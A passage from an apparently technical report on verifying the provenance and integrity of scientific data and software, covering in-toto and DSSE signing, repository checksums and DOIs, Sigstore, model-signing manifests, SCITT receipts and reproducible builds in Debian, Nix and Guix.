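Torres-Arias and colleagues studied 30 past attacks on software and estimated that their three deployments could have dealt with between 83% and 100% of such attacks. The analysis was done on paper and assumed that the project's owner was honest. Software users usually do trust the owner and worry about intruders, but readers of a scientific paper may doubt its authors. The head of the laboratory, who holds the layout key, may well be one of them. To address that doubt, somebody outside the laboratory should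 sign the layout, or at least hold a copy from before the experiment.

### Statements and envelopes

A link has one fixed set of fields, which suits a command that turns files into other files but not, for instance, a reviewer's approval. The in-toto project later designed a more general format. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* separates the files from the claim about them:

- **Subject:** the files that the statement concerns, each with its digest, such as clean.csv with digest c210.
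- **Predicate type:** an identifier for the kind of claim, so that software knows how to interpret the rest.
- **Predicate:** the claim itself, such as the command, the inputs and the time of the run.

The same format can therefore hold a record of the cleaning run, a colleague's approval of clean.py, or the build provenance that the SLSA framework defines for software. A checker matches a subject only by its digest, so renaming clean.csv to data_final.csv does not affect the match. A statement may list digests from several hash functions, and the specification accepts a file if any one of those digests matches. This means a checker that accepts a broken hash function could approve a forged file, so whoever runs the checker has to decide which functions to accept.

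Statements do not list the expected steps of a pipeline. A reader who receives three statements can link them by their digests, but needs a layout or some other policy to know whether a fourth is missing.

The signature goes in a wrapper called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). According to JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* documentation, the envelope holds the statement encoded as plain text characters, a label for the content type, and one or more signatures with the identifiers of their keys. The signature covers the label as well as the content, so nobody can pass off a signed document of one type as another.

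### Agreeing on the bytes

A hash function works on bytes, regardless of what they mean. The same plate reading can be written as 1840.5, 1840.50 or 1.8405e3, and each gives a different digest. If a researcher opens clean.csv in a spreadsheet program and saves it without changing anything, the program may rewrite the line endings, drop trailing zeros or reorder columns. The readings would be the same, but the next check would fail just as if someone had tampered with them.

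The easiest solution is to keep the original file and never save over it. DSSE takes this approach to signed documents. Its signature covers the exact bytes the signer produced, and in-toto's *Metadata Model* notes that the software is designed to avoid converting them to a standard form. The checker verifies the bytes before interpreting them.

Keeping the bytes is no help when two people, or two runs, produce the same content separately and want equal digests. They have to agree on one form before hashing, a process called canonicalization. *A Content-Addressed Workflow for Reproducible DANTE Gravitational-Wave Anomaly Analysis* (2026) does this for the settings of a pipeline that searches detector data for unusual signals. The software sorts the settings by name, removes unnecessary spaces and takes the SHA-256 digest. It then combines this digest with the identity of the source code,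 the storage locations and the digests of the commands, and hashes the combination:

run key = SHA-256(canonical form of the run's full description)

The run key becomes part of the folder's name. If someone changes a setting, the key changes too, so the software starts a new folder instead of reusing old results under new settings.

Measurements are harder to standardize than settings. A standard for clean.csv would have to fix the order of the columns, the line endings, the mark for an empty well and the format of each number. Writing 17 significant digits is enough to identify any value in the 64-bit format that most scientific programs use. But the values themselves can differ slightly between machines, because computers round after each operation. In that format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Two servers that add up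 the same wells in a different order could get totals that differ in the last digit, and so produce unrelated digests.

Rounding values before hashing does not guarantee that nearly equal results have the same digest. Rounded to two decimals, 0.1249999 becomes 0.12 and 0.1250001 becomes 0.13. Rounding also gives some different files the same digest, which lets someone make small changes unnoticed. It seems better to sign the exact output of each run and compare results from different machines using a stated numerical tolerance.

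*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) registered some of its files with OpenTimestamps, a free service that anchors digests in the Bitcoin blockchain. A new proof is incomplete until Bitcoin has recorded it, and completing the proof rewrites the proof file, which changes its digest. The paper's records already included the digest of the incomplete file, so the paper left the originals incomplete and told readers to complete a copy.

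### Ledgers shared between institutions

The binding laboratory controls all of its servers, but many projects cross institutions. One university might collect climate measurements, a second train a model on them and a third publish forecasts. In *Trustworthy Provenance for Big Data Science*, Marchioro, Velegrakis and colleagues (2025) propose a blockchain that the institutions run together, because a single organisation in charge of the shared record could lose it or tamper with it, perhaps decades later.

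A blockchain is a list of entries grouped into blocks, each containing the digest of the previous block. Several computers hold copies and follow a procedure to agree on the next block. Anyone can join a public blockchain such as Bitcoin, while a permissioned one admits only approved organisations. Marchioro and colleagues chose Hyperledger Fabric, an open-source permissioned system, partly because it avoids the energy-intensive computations that Bitcoin's computers use to reach agreement.

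The data and the provenance files stay on ordinary servers. For each file, the ledger holds a persistent identifier, location, digest, version number, list of owners and timestamp. To update a provenance record, a researcher's program signs a proposal and sends it to computers at several institutions. Each computer checks that the researcher has permission, looks up the current entry, raises the version number by one and signs the result. Once enough of them have signed, the update enters a block, and every member adds the block to its copy of the ledger. Nobody can alter a data file after publication, but its owner can mark it as invalid. If an archive retracts a faulty climate dataset, the system can flag the models and figures that depend on it.

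The earlier designs SciBlock and SciLedger also store workflow records on a blockchain. SciLedger lets a new workflow branch off from existing ones or merge them, and invalidates only the records that a fault affects. SciCheck also uses such a ledger, and has other participants re-run computations.

Whether scientists need a blockchain depends on what a simpler signed log cannot do. The comparison below assumes that one known organisation runs a transparency log and several universities keep copies of the log's signed digests.

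| Problem | Signed log | Permissioned blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| The operator rewrites an old entry | The universities detect the change | The other members reject the change |
| The operator refuses an entry | The laboratory has to use another log | Other members can still accept it |
| The operator closes down | Copies remain, but new entries need a new log | The remaining members carry on |
| Two people update one record at once | The log holds both, and someone has to choose | The members agree on an order |
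| A laboratory submits invented data | No protection | No protection |

The log does nearly as well at showing that a file existed on a certain date and has not changed since, and it needs far fewer servers. Most of the extra protection concerns records that several institutions edit, such as lists of retracted datasets. Even there, the design of Marchioro and colleagues still requires trust in the provenance manager to update each record correctly, in a service that resolves the identifiers and in authorities that issue certificates to users.

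A permissioned system avoids much of the wasted computing power that Jones objects to in blockchains, but its speed is still an open question because Marchioro and colleagues published no performance measurements. They were still building their five use cases, including a planned test between Trento and two US national laboratories.

Signed logs have mostly been enough for software developers. *SoK* (Okafor, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2024), a survey of defenses against attacks on software, describes how Sigstore's log ties files to the identities of their signers, while in-toto detects tampering between steps. Research institutions that already know each other could use the same combination, and add a blockchain if they need a record that none of them would let another run. A group that only wants an independent date can use OpenTimestamps without running a ledger.

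### Steps that leave no record

Comparing digests reveals some missing steps. If the laboratory withheld the link for the cleaning step, a reader would notice that the fit had an input, c210, that no earlier link listed as an output.

Other omissions leave no gap in the links. Suppose the laboratory's protocol calls for a control plate without any protein, to confirm that the drug doesn't glow by itself. The fit doesn't use any file from this control, so the links from plate.csv to fit.json still connect if nobody ran it, or if the laboratory ran it and left out a result it disliked. Omitting other fits to the same readings, or plates that the laboratory decided not to use, also leaves no gap.

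A reader can detect a missing control only if the laboratory declared it beforehand. If the control is a step in the in-toto layout, verification stops when that step has no link, even though the step contributes nothing to the final file. In PROV, an activity can also refer to a plan, but the plan is optional and W3C doesn't prescribe what it should contain.

The laboratory should get a timestamp on the signed layout before the plate reader runs, because an author who writes the layout after seeing the results can leave out the control. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* followed this order for a randomised experiment. The researchers sealed their plan, obtained a signed time for it, and set up the pipeline to stop unless that time was earlier than the public "pulse" used in the random assignment. For each phase they also combined the digests of all the files into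 one digest, as a transparency log does.

Declaring the steps doesn't limit how often someone repeats them, because a layout sets a minimum number of signed links for a step but no maximum. A link file's name consists of the step and part of the signer's key, so a second run by the same server produces a file with the same name. The laboratory could fit the curve ten times and hand over only the last link. The gravitational-wave workflow handles repeats better by giving each attempt its own identifier and folder and adding its start and finish to a running list. If an attempt stops partway, the software marks it as interrupted. Whoever owns the computer could still delete the list, so the software would need to send the entries to an outside log as each attempt begins.

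Much research has no fixed list of steps to declare, because scientists often choose the next analysis after looking at the last one. CNCF TAG Security's *in-toto security self-assessment*, from the security group of the foundation that hosts in-toto, recommends the tool mainly for processes that are already documented or automated. The laboratory could declare the parts it knows in advance, such as the reading, the control and the rule for discarding wells, and label later steps as exploratory. If the plan changes, in-toto lets the owner replace the layout with a newer one. Logging every version publicly would let readers see what changed and when.

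A file may also be absent for a good reason, such as patient privacy, and readers need to be able to distinguish this from a lost or hidden step. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes a research program that can replace selected files in an exported package with descriptions of them. The program refuses some omissions when the same bytes also appear in evidence that has to stay. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) replaces the text of AI prompts and answers with their digests, so that anyone who later receives the text can confirm it is the original. A digest hides a long text well, but it can reveal a short value. If a withheld file contained only a patient's blood group, anyone could hash the eight common blood groups and see which digest matched.

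## What a repository or registry attests

The laboratory's signatures and links stay on its own servers until it deposits its files in an archive that readers can access. An archive that accepts plate.csv can vouch for the exact bytes it received, the account that sent them and the time they arrived, but not for anything that happened in the laboratory, because its staff were not there.

Zenodo, CERN's general-purpose research repository, publishes a page called a record for each deposit. Its terms of use are one such record, Smith's *Zenodo Terms of Use* (2021). The page lists the creator's name, a publication date of 27 January 2021, and a 75.4 kB PDF with a digest that begins d12e.

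How much the account proves depends on the archive. Figshare's *Data Integrity and Authenticity Policy* requires only a valid email address, and depositors can choose whether to link an ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers. Dataverse is open-source repository software that universities install themselves, so practice varies. According to Dataverse's *R07. Data Integrity and Authenticity*, Norway's DataverseNO requires a login through the national academic system, and a curator at Tilburg University checks that each depositor works there. The Qualitative Data Repository has no formal identity check, but its curators usually speak to depositors by phone or Skype. Even the strictest login identifies only the account holder, so if an AI agent deposits clean.csv with a researcher's credentials, the record names the researcher.

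### Checks of content

Most archives do not evaluate the science in the deposits they accept. Zenodo's help page *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* states that the repository does not assess the correctness or quality of submissions, and the University of Edinburgh's *Submission policy* makes depositors solely responsible for the validity and authenticity of their deposits.

Zenodo's policy *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* forbids depositors from presenting AI-generated data as real observations and holds them responsible for errors their tools introduce. It also expects them to disclose substantial use of AI, though failing to do so is not by itself a reason to remove a record. These rules give Zenodo grounds to act against fake datasets, but don't help anyone detect them.

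Curators can catch some problems. At Tilburg, a curator compares each data file with the depositor's written description and contacts the depositor or the research department about any doubts. Archives for a single type of data can check more. The Protein Data Bank collects the experimental measurements along with each model of a protein's structure and publishes a report on how well the two agree. This exposes careless models, but someone who invents a structure can also calculate measurements to match it.

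### Checksums

Archives usually call a digest a checksum. Zenodo's *Infrastructure* page describes two for each file, both computed with MD5, a hash function from 1992. The website's software uses one to detect changes to the file that it did not make itself. CERN's storage system uses the other to find and repair damaged copies. Zenodo also keeps two copies of every file on different servers and makes a daily backup about 3.5 km away.

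MD5 is adequate for detecting disk errors but not for stopping a dishonest author. Since 2004, researchers have known how to construct two different files with the same MD5 digest, and a laptop can now do it in seconds. An author could therefore deposit an honest image and later hand out a doctored one that matches the checksum on the record. An outsider has no known practical way to make a new file that matches the MD5 digest of someone else's file. Authors can avoid this doubt by printing a SHA-256 digest in the paper.

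The EIDC, a British archive for environmental data, computes the MD5 and SHA-256 digests of the files it receives and lists them in a report to the depositor. The laboratory could use this report to confirm that plate.csv arrived with its original digest, 9f3c. The Digital Preservation Coalition's handbook advises archives to check each incoming file against any digest that came with it, and to create a digest if none did, as the most basic of four levels of care.

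Dataverse uses MD5 for file checksums by default. Administrators can choose a stronger function, though the repository may then contain more than one kind of digest. In *Fixity Checks and Checksum* (Lake, 2025), a University of Virginia librarian reported a mixture of MD5 and SHA-1 digests after one laboratory uploaded its files by a different route. Before publishing a dataset, Dataverse compares the stored files with their checksums. Administrators can skip this check for large files or datasets, but the configuration guide strongly recommends periodic checks if they do.

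Dataverse adds a second digest for tables, which avoids much of the trouble caused when a spreadsheet program rewrites clean.csv without changing a reading. According to Dataverse's *Universal Numerical Fingerprint (UNF)*, the software hashes a canonical form of the values instead of the file, so the same table saved by two statistics programs, SPSS and Stata, has the same UNF. The canonical form rounds numbers, by default to seven significant digits, so a change in the ninth digit doesn't change the UNF. Only tables that the software manages to import receive one, as the developer Philip Durbin explained in *How does UNF (and MD5) work in Dataverse?* (2019).

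### DOIs, hashes and Software Heritage identifiers

A DOI, the identifier that papers use to cite a dataset, refers to a record in an archive. The archive decides which files the record contains and can change them without changing the DOI. A hash identifies particular bytes and cannot be reassigned, but it contains no information about where those bytes are stored or who made them.

Zenodo registers one DOI for each version of a deposit and another for all versions together. In the example in *What is DOI versioning?*, a program with releases 1.0 and 1.1 has three DOIs. A paper that cites only the shared DOI does not identify which release its authors used.

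Even the DOI of a single version does not fix the bytes immediately. Zenodo's *Manage files* says depositors can add, remove or modify files for a month after publication. Since December 2025 they have been able to do this, or delete the record, without asking the support team, according to OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025). If a reviewer downloads clean.csv on day 3 and the laboratory corrects it on day 20, they hold different files under one DOI, though neither has done anything wrong. Zenodo's *Manage versions* says the files behind a specific version did not change, which is true only after the month is over. Titles and author names stay editable indefinitely, according to *Can I edit records after they have been published?*.

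Dataverse, by contrast, keeps one DOI for all versions of a dataset. Its *Dataset + File Management* explains that adding or removing a file after publication requires a new major version, such as 2.0. A citation therefore needs the version number as well as the DOI. ORTOLANG's *Data integrity* describes a third approach, in which the French language-data archive names each file on disk by its hash.

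| | Zenodo | Dataverse | ORTOLANG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two MD5 checksums | MD5 by default, plus a UNF for tables | SHA fingerprint, which is also the stored file's name |
| Changing a published file | Possible for 30 days, then only in justified cases | Requires a new version | Impossible, because a changed file is stored as a new one |
| Identifier for a new version | New DOI | Same DOI, new version number | New fingerprint for each changed file |

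Software Heritage, a public archive of source code that the French research institute Inria launched in 2016, puts the hash in the identifier. The identifier for clean.py would begin *swh:1:cnt:* and end with a 40-character hash. Here *cnt* means the contents of one file, and *dir* would mean a folder. A folder's hash covers the names and hashes of everything in it, and the hash of a saved revision also covers its author, date, message and preceding revisions. Changing one character of clean.py therefore changes the identifiers of the file, its folder and the revision.

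Someone with a copy of the script can compute its identifier without contacting the archive. Someone with only the identifier can look up the script in the archive and tell if the archive returned a different one. The hash is SHA-1, for which researchers produced a collision in 2017, so a separate SHA-256 digest is worth recording. The identifier also gives less information about credit than a DOI, since a file's hash doesn't cover its title or authors. A paper can cite the DOI for the project and the Software Heritage identifier for the exact code.

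### How Sigstore signs without a long-lived key

A reader who downloads clean.csv from Zenodo over a secure connection has good reason to think the file came from Zenodo. If the reader passes it to a colleague, the colleague has to go back to the website to check where it came from. Neither Zenodo's *Infrastructure* page nor Dataverse's guide to managing files describes a digital signature that could confirm a file's origin without the website.

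Signatures are rare partly because private keys are hard to look after. A researcher has to store one securely for years, and anyone who copies it can sign as that researcher. Sigstore avoids storing keys by creating a new one for each signature. Signing clean.csv would work like this:

1. The signing program generates a key pair in the computer's memory.
2. The researcher logs in through an existing account, such as one with Google or GitHub. The login service returns a signed token that confirms, for example, that the session belongs to ana@binding-lab.example.
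3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to Ana's address for about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the file and deletes the private key.
5. The program sends the file's digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor adds an entry and returns a receipt.

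A colleague who receives the file also needs the signature, certificate and receipt, which are stored together in a small file called a bundle. The colleague's software confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the public key in the certificate matches the signature on clean.csv, and that the log contains the entry. It also uses a trusted timestamp, from the log or a time-stamping authority, to confirm that Ana signed while the certificate was valid.

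Finally, the software must compare the identity in the certificate with the one the colleague expects, a check that is easy to forget. An intruder could edit clean.csv, log in with their own account and obtain a valid Sigstore signature. The certificate would show the intruder's address instead of Ana's, so software that accepts any address would accept the forgery. The colleague therefore has to get Ana's address from a trustworthy source, such as the paper.

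The method moves trust to the login service and Sigstore's operators. Anyone who steals Ana's login can sign as her. The public log contains the file's digest, not its contents, but it also permanently displays her address and the time she signed, which a laboratory may not want before publication.

### Package registries

Software registries were the first large users of Sigstore. A registry is a repository of packages, pieces of software that other programs install and use. If clean.py reads its data with a package from PyPI, the main registry for Python, an altered package could change every reading even though clean.py stayed the same.

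An automated service, rather than a person, usually signs the package. The developer keeps the source code on GitHub, where a script called a workflow builds and publishes the package. GitHub vouches for the workflow as Google would vouch for Ana, so the Sigstore certificate names the workflow and its repository instead of an email address.

- **npm provenance**, which the main JavaScript registry introduced in 2023, links a package to the source code and workflow that built it.
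- **PyPI attestations**, introduced in 2024, let a publisher upload signed statements with each package. PyPI checks that the signer is the workflow that the project registered as its publisher.
- **GitHub artifact attestations**, also from 2024, extend the method to any file that a workflow produces, whether or not a registry ever receives it.

The GitHub version could be useful for research data. If the laboratory ran clean.py in a GitHub workflow, the attestation would record that this workflow, at this revision of the code, produced a file with digest c210. Readers would no longer have to trust the laboratory about which script made clean.csv. They would still have to find out where the workflow got plate.csv, because the workflow would process invented readings in the same way as real ones.

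None of these statements shows which registry a user got the package from. McCann (2026) points out in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* that a package signed through Sigstore carries the same signature whichever registry distributes it. This matters for dependency confusion attacks, in which an attacker publishes a package on a public registry with the same name as one on a company's private registry, but a higher version number. The company's computers may then install the attacker's version. In 2021, the researcher Alex Birsan showed that this worked against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations.

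McCann, whose company is developing a competing system, proposes that the publisher sign each package when creating it and the registry countersign when accepting it. The installing computer would keep a list of which registry may supply which package names and reject everything else. The npm registry has signed packages with its own key since 2022, although McCann credits only NuGet and Hex with addressing registry identity.

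Data archives could adopt the countersignature without the rest of the system. Ana would sign clean.csv, and the archive would sign a statement containing the file's digest, her account and the time of arrival. Anyone with copies of both could then check the archive's part of the history without visiting its website, even after the archive had closed.

### Signing models and datasets

A dataset may consist of thousands of files. A separate signature on each would be slow to check and would not show whether a file was missing. Developers of AI models have the same problem, since a model comes as large files of numerical weights plus settings and other supporting files. The model-signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, solves it with a single signature over a list of the files.

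The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains how to sign a model. The software hashes every file and writes the names and digests into a manifest, formatted as an in-toto statement. It wraps the manifest in a DSSE envelope, signs it, and saves the result as a separate file next to the model. The signer can use Sigstore or an ordinary long-lived key. To check the model, software verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares each digest with the manifest. Someone who needs only part of a model can check that part alone.

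NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog this way since March 2025. In the SciPy conference talk *From Model to Trust*, Google engineer Maruseac (2025) extended the method to datasets and other associated files, with one manifest for all of them. Linking these records would let a user identify which models were trained on a dataset later found to be corrupted. For the binding laboratory, one manifest could cover plate.csv, clean.py, clean.csv and fit.json, and the check would fail if any of them were missing or altered.

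The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that signed statements include claims about how a model was made or how it scored on a test, as well as digests. A signature shows only who made a claim, so the coalition is too generous in saying that consumers who trust the signer and find the signature valid can believe the claims. As the coalition notes, users know whom to stop trusting if a claim proves false, but by then they may have relied on it.

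SFO Museum, at San Francisco International Airport, has tried signing data on a smaller scale. It publishes vector embeddings of its photographs. An embedding is a list of numbers that an AI model computes from an image, so that similar images get similar numbers. *Asserting claims* (Cope, 2026) explains that the museum decided to sign the embeddings because nobody can check one by looking at it. A few altered numbers would go unnoticed, and recomputing the embedding may not reveal them either, because models do not always return the same numbers for the same image.

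The museum's software converts each row of the embeddings file to a standard text format, computes its SHA-256 digest and signs it. A second file lists the image, model, digest and signature for each row. The museum publishes its public keys alongside the data and has saved copies of the keys in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. If an intruder replaced both the data and the keys on the museum's server, the new keys would not match the archived copies.

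Cope wanted to use Content Credentials for the museum's images and the same certificate for its data. But C2PA's standard covers media files, not tables of numbers, and the cheapest suitable certificate Cope found cost $500 a year. The museum instead used a certificate that Amazon issues for websites. Such certificates are not meant for signing data, and some checking tools may reject them.

Signing each row separately lets a user verify a single embedding, but the user cannot detect the loss of a row if its signature is lost too. A signed manifest for the whole file would reveal the loss. The signature records also contain no timestamp, so a user who finds them after the certificate has expired cannot tell when the museum signed. Cope describes the project as exploratory, and the museum has not yet signed the embeddings it computed from other institutions' images, such as the Smithsonian's.

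### SCITT: a common format for receipts

Sigstore's log has its own format, and so do most other transparency logs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, set up a working group called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) to define a common one. The group submitted its architecture document for approval in 2025. Its design has these parts:

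- **A signed statement** is a claim about a file or product, signed by its issuer. The design leaves the content of the claim open, so it could be an inspection report or an in-toto statement.
- **A transparency service** checks that the statement meets its registration policy, for example that the issuer has a certificate from an approved authority, and adds it to a transparency log.
- **A receipt** is the service's signed proof that the statement is in the log.

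The issuer attaches the receipt to the statement, and anyone who receives both can check them offline. The service checks only whether the issuer was allowed to submit the statement, not whether the claim is true.

Suppose Zenodo signed a statement that it had received a file with digest c210 from Ana's account at 14:05 on 14 August, then registered the statement with a log run by a national library, which issued a receipt. If someone later replaced the file and altered Zenodo's database to match, the receipt would contradict the new record. Zenodo's staff could not remove the log entry without the library's help, and monitors could detect the removal even if the library did help. A journal could check receipts from the library's log and a university's log with the same software, so each archive could choose its own log.

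### The time before deposit

All these statements cover custody, meaning who held the file and whether it changed in their care. An archive's custody begins at deposit. Suppose the plate reader ran on 2 March, the head of the laboratory deleted three awkward wells from clean.csv in April, and Ana deposited the files on 14 August. Zenodo would compute a correct digest of the edited file, and every later check would pass. A countersignature and a receipt would make it harder to dispute that the edited file arrived on 14 August, but they would not show what happened to the data in the five months before.

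Depositing earlier shortens this period. Dataverse installations can offer embargoes, which publish a dataset's description but block access to its files until a set date. The laboratory could deposit plate.csv on the evening of 2 March and keep it private until the paper appears. A version edited in April would then differ from the deposited copy, which the laboratory no longer controls.

The remaining hours need evidence from the laboratory, such as the plate reader's signature and the in-toto links. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly recommends that developers sign a model when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. An archive could check such evidence on arrival and include the result in its own statement. Dataverse does a simple version of this if an administrator enables its BagIt support, which is off by default. It compares the checksums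 listed in a bag with the uploaded files and reports any mismatch, but it doesn't verify who signed the list.

Dataverse can also accept a provenance file in the W3C's format and make it permanent when the dataset is published. The administrator has to enable this feature too, and at present only people with permission to edit the dataset can see the file.

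## Reproducible builds of analysis software

Suppose the plate reader has signed plate.csv, both servers have signed their links, and Zenodo holds the files. There is still no evidence that the program that fitted the curve matches its published source code. The laboratory wrote the program in C and published the source as fit.c, but the fitting server ran machine instructions that a compiler had translated from the source. If someone changed a line before compiling, so that the program ignored wells that spoil the curve, the published source would not show the change and every signature would still be valid.

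The fitting server could add the program's digest, say 5d0e, to its signed link. Readers would then know which file ran, but not which source code it came from. Scripts have the same problem because, although anyone can read clean.py, the Python interpreter that runs it and the numerical packages it calls contain compiled code that the laboratory downloaded.

In 2020, investigators found that intruders had entered the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and inserted malicious code during compilation. The company then signed the compromised software with its own key. Inspecting the source code in SolarWinds' repository would not have revealed the attack.

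### What makes a build reproducible

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the program bit for bit. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) quotes this definition from the Reproducible Builds project, which grew out of the free operating system Debian. The environment includes the compiler, the libraries and settings such as the system's language setting. The program's publisher decides which of these matter, and the project recommends keeping the list short. The requirement covers the finished program or package, but usually not the build's log files.

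If fit.c builds reproducibly, a reader can compile it, compute the digest of the result and compare it with 5d0e. In practice, two honest builds often differ. For example, fit.c might print the date and time of its own compilation in its help text. Two builds a second apart would then have unrelated digests, although both programs would fit the curve identically. These are the usual causes:

| Cause | How it changes the program | Usual fix |
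|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A build tool writes the current time into the file | Set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a variable that many tools use instead of the clock, to the date of the last source change |
| File order | The computer lists files in no fixed order, and the build packs them in that order | Sort the list first |
| Paths | The program contains the name of the folder where someone compiled it, such as /home/ana/fit | Always build in a folder with the same name, or have the compiler replace the name |
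| Parallelism | Several processes write their results in whatever order they finish | Sort the results before writing them, or use one process |
| Unpinned dependencies | An instruction to install a package fetches the newest version that day | Specify the exact version and its digest |
| Machine details | The build records the operating system's version or the number of processor cores | Leave them out, or use fixed values |

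The project maintains tools for finding such problems, including diffoscope, which locates the differences between two files, and disorderfs, a file system that deliberately varies details such as the order in which it lists files (Reproducible Builds, 2026). A developer who builds fit.c on disorderfs can check before release whether the result depends on that order.

Known causes don't explain every mismatch between builds. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) ran diffoscope on tens of thousands of mismatched packages. Build dates appeared in 14.8% of them, and the other three causes they searched for automatically appeared in 1.3% to 2.2% each. Together the four accounted for only 19.7%. They also examined 100 changes that had made a package reproducible, and in 93 cases found no sign that the maintainer had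 intended that. Most were routine updates.

### How rebuilders compare hashes

A rebuilder is a person or organisation that compiles published software again and checks whether the digests match. Debian's rebuilding service works as follows:

1. When Debian's own server compiles a package, it saves a .buildinfo file that lists the environment it used.
2. The rebuilder's software, rebuilderd, recreates that environment from the list and compiles the same source code.
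3. It compares the result with the package that Debian distributes to users.

Suppose two rebuilders do this for the laboratory's fitting program, whose published digest is 5d0e:

| Rebuilder A | Rebuilder B | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5d0e | 5d0e | The program matches its source |
| 5d0e | 30bf | Something is different or wrong on B's machine |
| 30bf | 30bf | The laboratory compiled different source code, used a setting it did not declare, or published a program that someone had altered |
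| 30bf | 88c2 | The build is not reproducible, so the comparison can't show whether anyone altered the program |

A single mismatch therefore shows only that one machine could not recreate the published file. The rebuilder has to run diffoscope and get a second opinion before accusing anyone. Mismatches also have to be rare to be useful as a warning. If most packages fail because of timestamps, nobody is likely to investigate the one that fails because of a backdoor. Levsen lists the causes as timestamps, then build paths, then "all the rest", and warns that there might be backdoors somewhere among them.

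The rebuilders must also be independent. Levsen, who helps run Debian's service, asked his audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him and encouraged them to set up their own rebuilders. Five or six rebuilders were checking Debian in May 2026. Levsen describes using transparency logs to compare their results as future work.

### Debian, Nix and Guix

Debian has been repairing its existing packages to make them reproducible. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), 24% of packages were reproducible in the first mass rebuild in September 2013. Fixes to a few shared build tools raised this to 67% by January 2014. Progress since then has depended on thousands of separate repairs, and Levsen counts 4,347 fixed bugs related to reproducibility.

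In May 2026 Debian began to enforce reproducibility. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that the software that moves packages into the next release would block new packages that rebuilders can't reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible, though maintainers could request exceptions. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

Nix, a package manager that works on several operating systems, instead treats a package as a function of its inputs. The recipe for the fitting program would name the digest of the source code, the compiler, the libraries and the build commands. Nix hashes these and uses the hash in the name of the program's folder. If the laboratory changes the compiler, the folder's name changes, so the old and new versions can exist side by side. Nix compiles the program in a sandbox, an isolated space that contains only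 the declared inputs, so the build can't use a library that happens to be on Ana's computer.

Most Nix users download compiled programs from the project's server. Nix computes a package's folder name before the build, so the name identifies the inputs and not the resulting program. Two machines could put different files in folders with the same name. A user can check for this with a command that rebuilds a package and compares it with the downloaded copy.

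Malka and Engelen (2026) built *Lila*, a system for sharing the results of reproducibility checks. After each build, the participant's computer signs a statement containing the digests of the recipe and the files it produced, and sends it to a server. Anyone can then see whether independent builders got the same files from the same recipe. Lila had collected more than 150,000 reports by the time of the paper, though they all still go through one central server.

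Guix uses the same model as Nix. Its *challenge* command compares programs from download servers with each other and with local builds, and its *time-machine* command gives access to an earlier version of the whole package collection. A reader could therefore recreate a paper's software environment years later from one Guix revision and a short list of packages, provided the source code was still available.

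Neither approach yet protects someone who just installs a package. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann point out that users would need signed results from several builders, a place to download the finished programs, and a package manager that rejects a program if the builders' results differ. Little of this infrastructure existed when they did their study.

### How much software is reproducible

The study of Nixpkgs, Nix's package collection, is the largest of its kind. Malka and his co-authors used 17 snapshots dated from July 2017 to April 2023, rebuilt the packages between June and October 2024, and compared them with the copies the project had built at the time. The table lists their result with rates for Debian, the Android app store F-Droid, the Python registry PyPI and Docker. The rates come from tests of different difficulty, so they don't form a ranking.

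| Software | Test | Bit-for-bit identical |
|---|---|---|
| Nixpkgs, 709,816 builds | Rebuild of packages from 2017 to 2023 | 69% to 91%, depending on the snapshot |
| Debian's next release, for common PC processors | Rebuild of the distributed packages, May 2026 | 97.2% |
| Debian's current release, same processors | The same test | 95.6% |
| F-Droid, 18,904 app versions that had passed before | Rebuild of versions from 2018 to 2026 | 94% of the 83% that still built |
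| PyPI, 12,180 popular releases | Rebuild with two automated tools, 2026 | 15.4% with one tool, 19.1% with the other |
| Docker, 2,000 GitHub projects | Two builds on the same system | 2.7% of the 1,123 that built |
| Docker, 5,298 builds from 2023 | Rebuild less than two years later | None |

Debian also runs an older test that compiles each package under deliberately varied conditions. Reproducible Builds reports that 96.9% of packages in the current release passed it on the same processors, which is close to the newer figure even though the tests differ.

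The Nixpkgs rate rose over time, with one large exception. In June 2020 the share of reproducible Python packages fell by almost 90 percentage points, to 6%, because an update to pip, Python's installation program, changed how it compiled files. By April 2023 the Python share was 98%. A fault in one tool can therefore make thousands of packages look suspicious at once.

The study downloaded each package's compiler and libraries from the project's server instead of building them from scratch. *Nix* (2026), a review of the system, argues that full rebuilds would give similar rates, because earlier work had recreated 99.99% of build environments. But that work showed only that Nix selects the same components again, not that each component compiles to the same bytes.

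Building old software also depends on what someone has archived. More than 99% of the old Nix packages still compiled, with help from copies of source code on the project's server. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) found that 17% of its app versions no longer built, although all had once been reproducible. Missing dependencies caused 76% of these failures.

Python's figures matter more to scientists, who use its packages heavily. *No Snake Oil* (2026), by Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, attributes many of the mismatches to differences that don't affect what the program does. Their tool applies fixed rules to remove such differences before comparing, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from the same source code. Comparing files this way is a form of semantic reproducibility, which *They don't care about this* (2026) defines as identical behavior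 from files that may differ. It makes more packages checkable, but the reader has to trust the rules as well as the hash function. In *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (2026), Cannon notes that the registry has no defined way to perform a reproducible build, but that merely recording the software used in each build would help people find packages made with a compromised tool.

#### Docker containers

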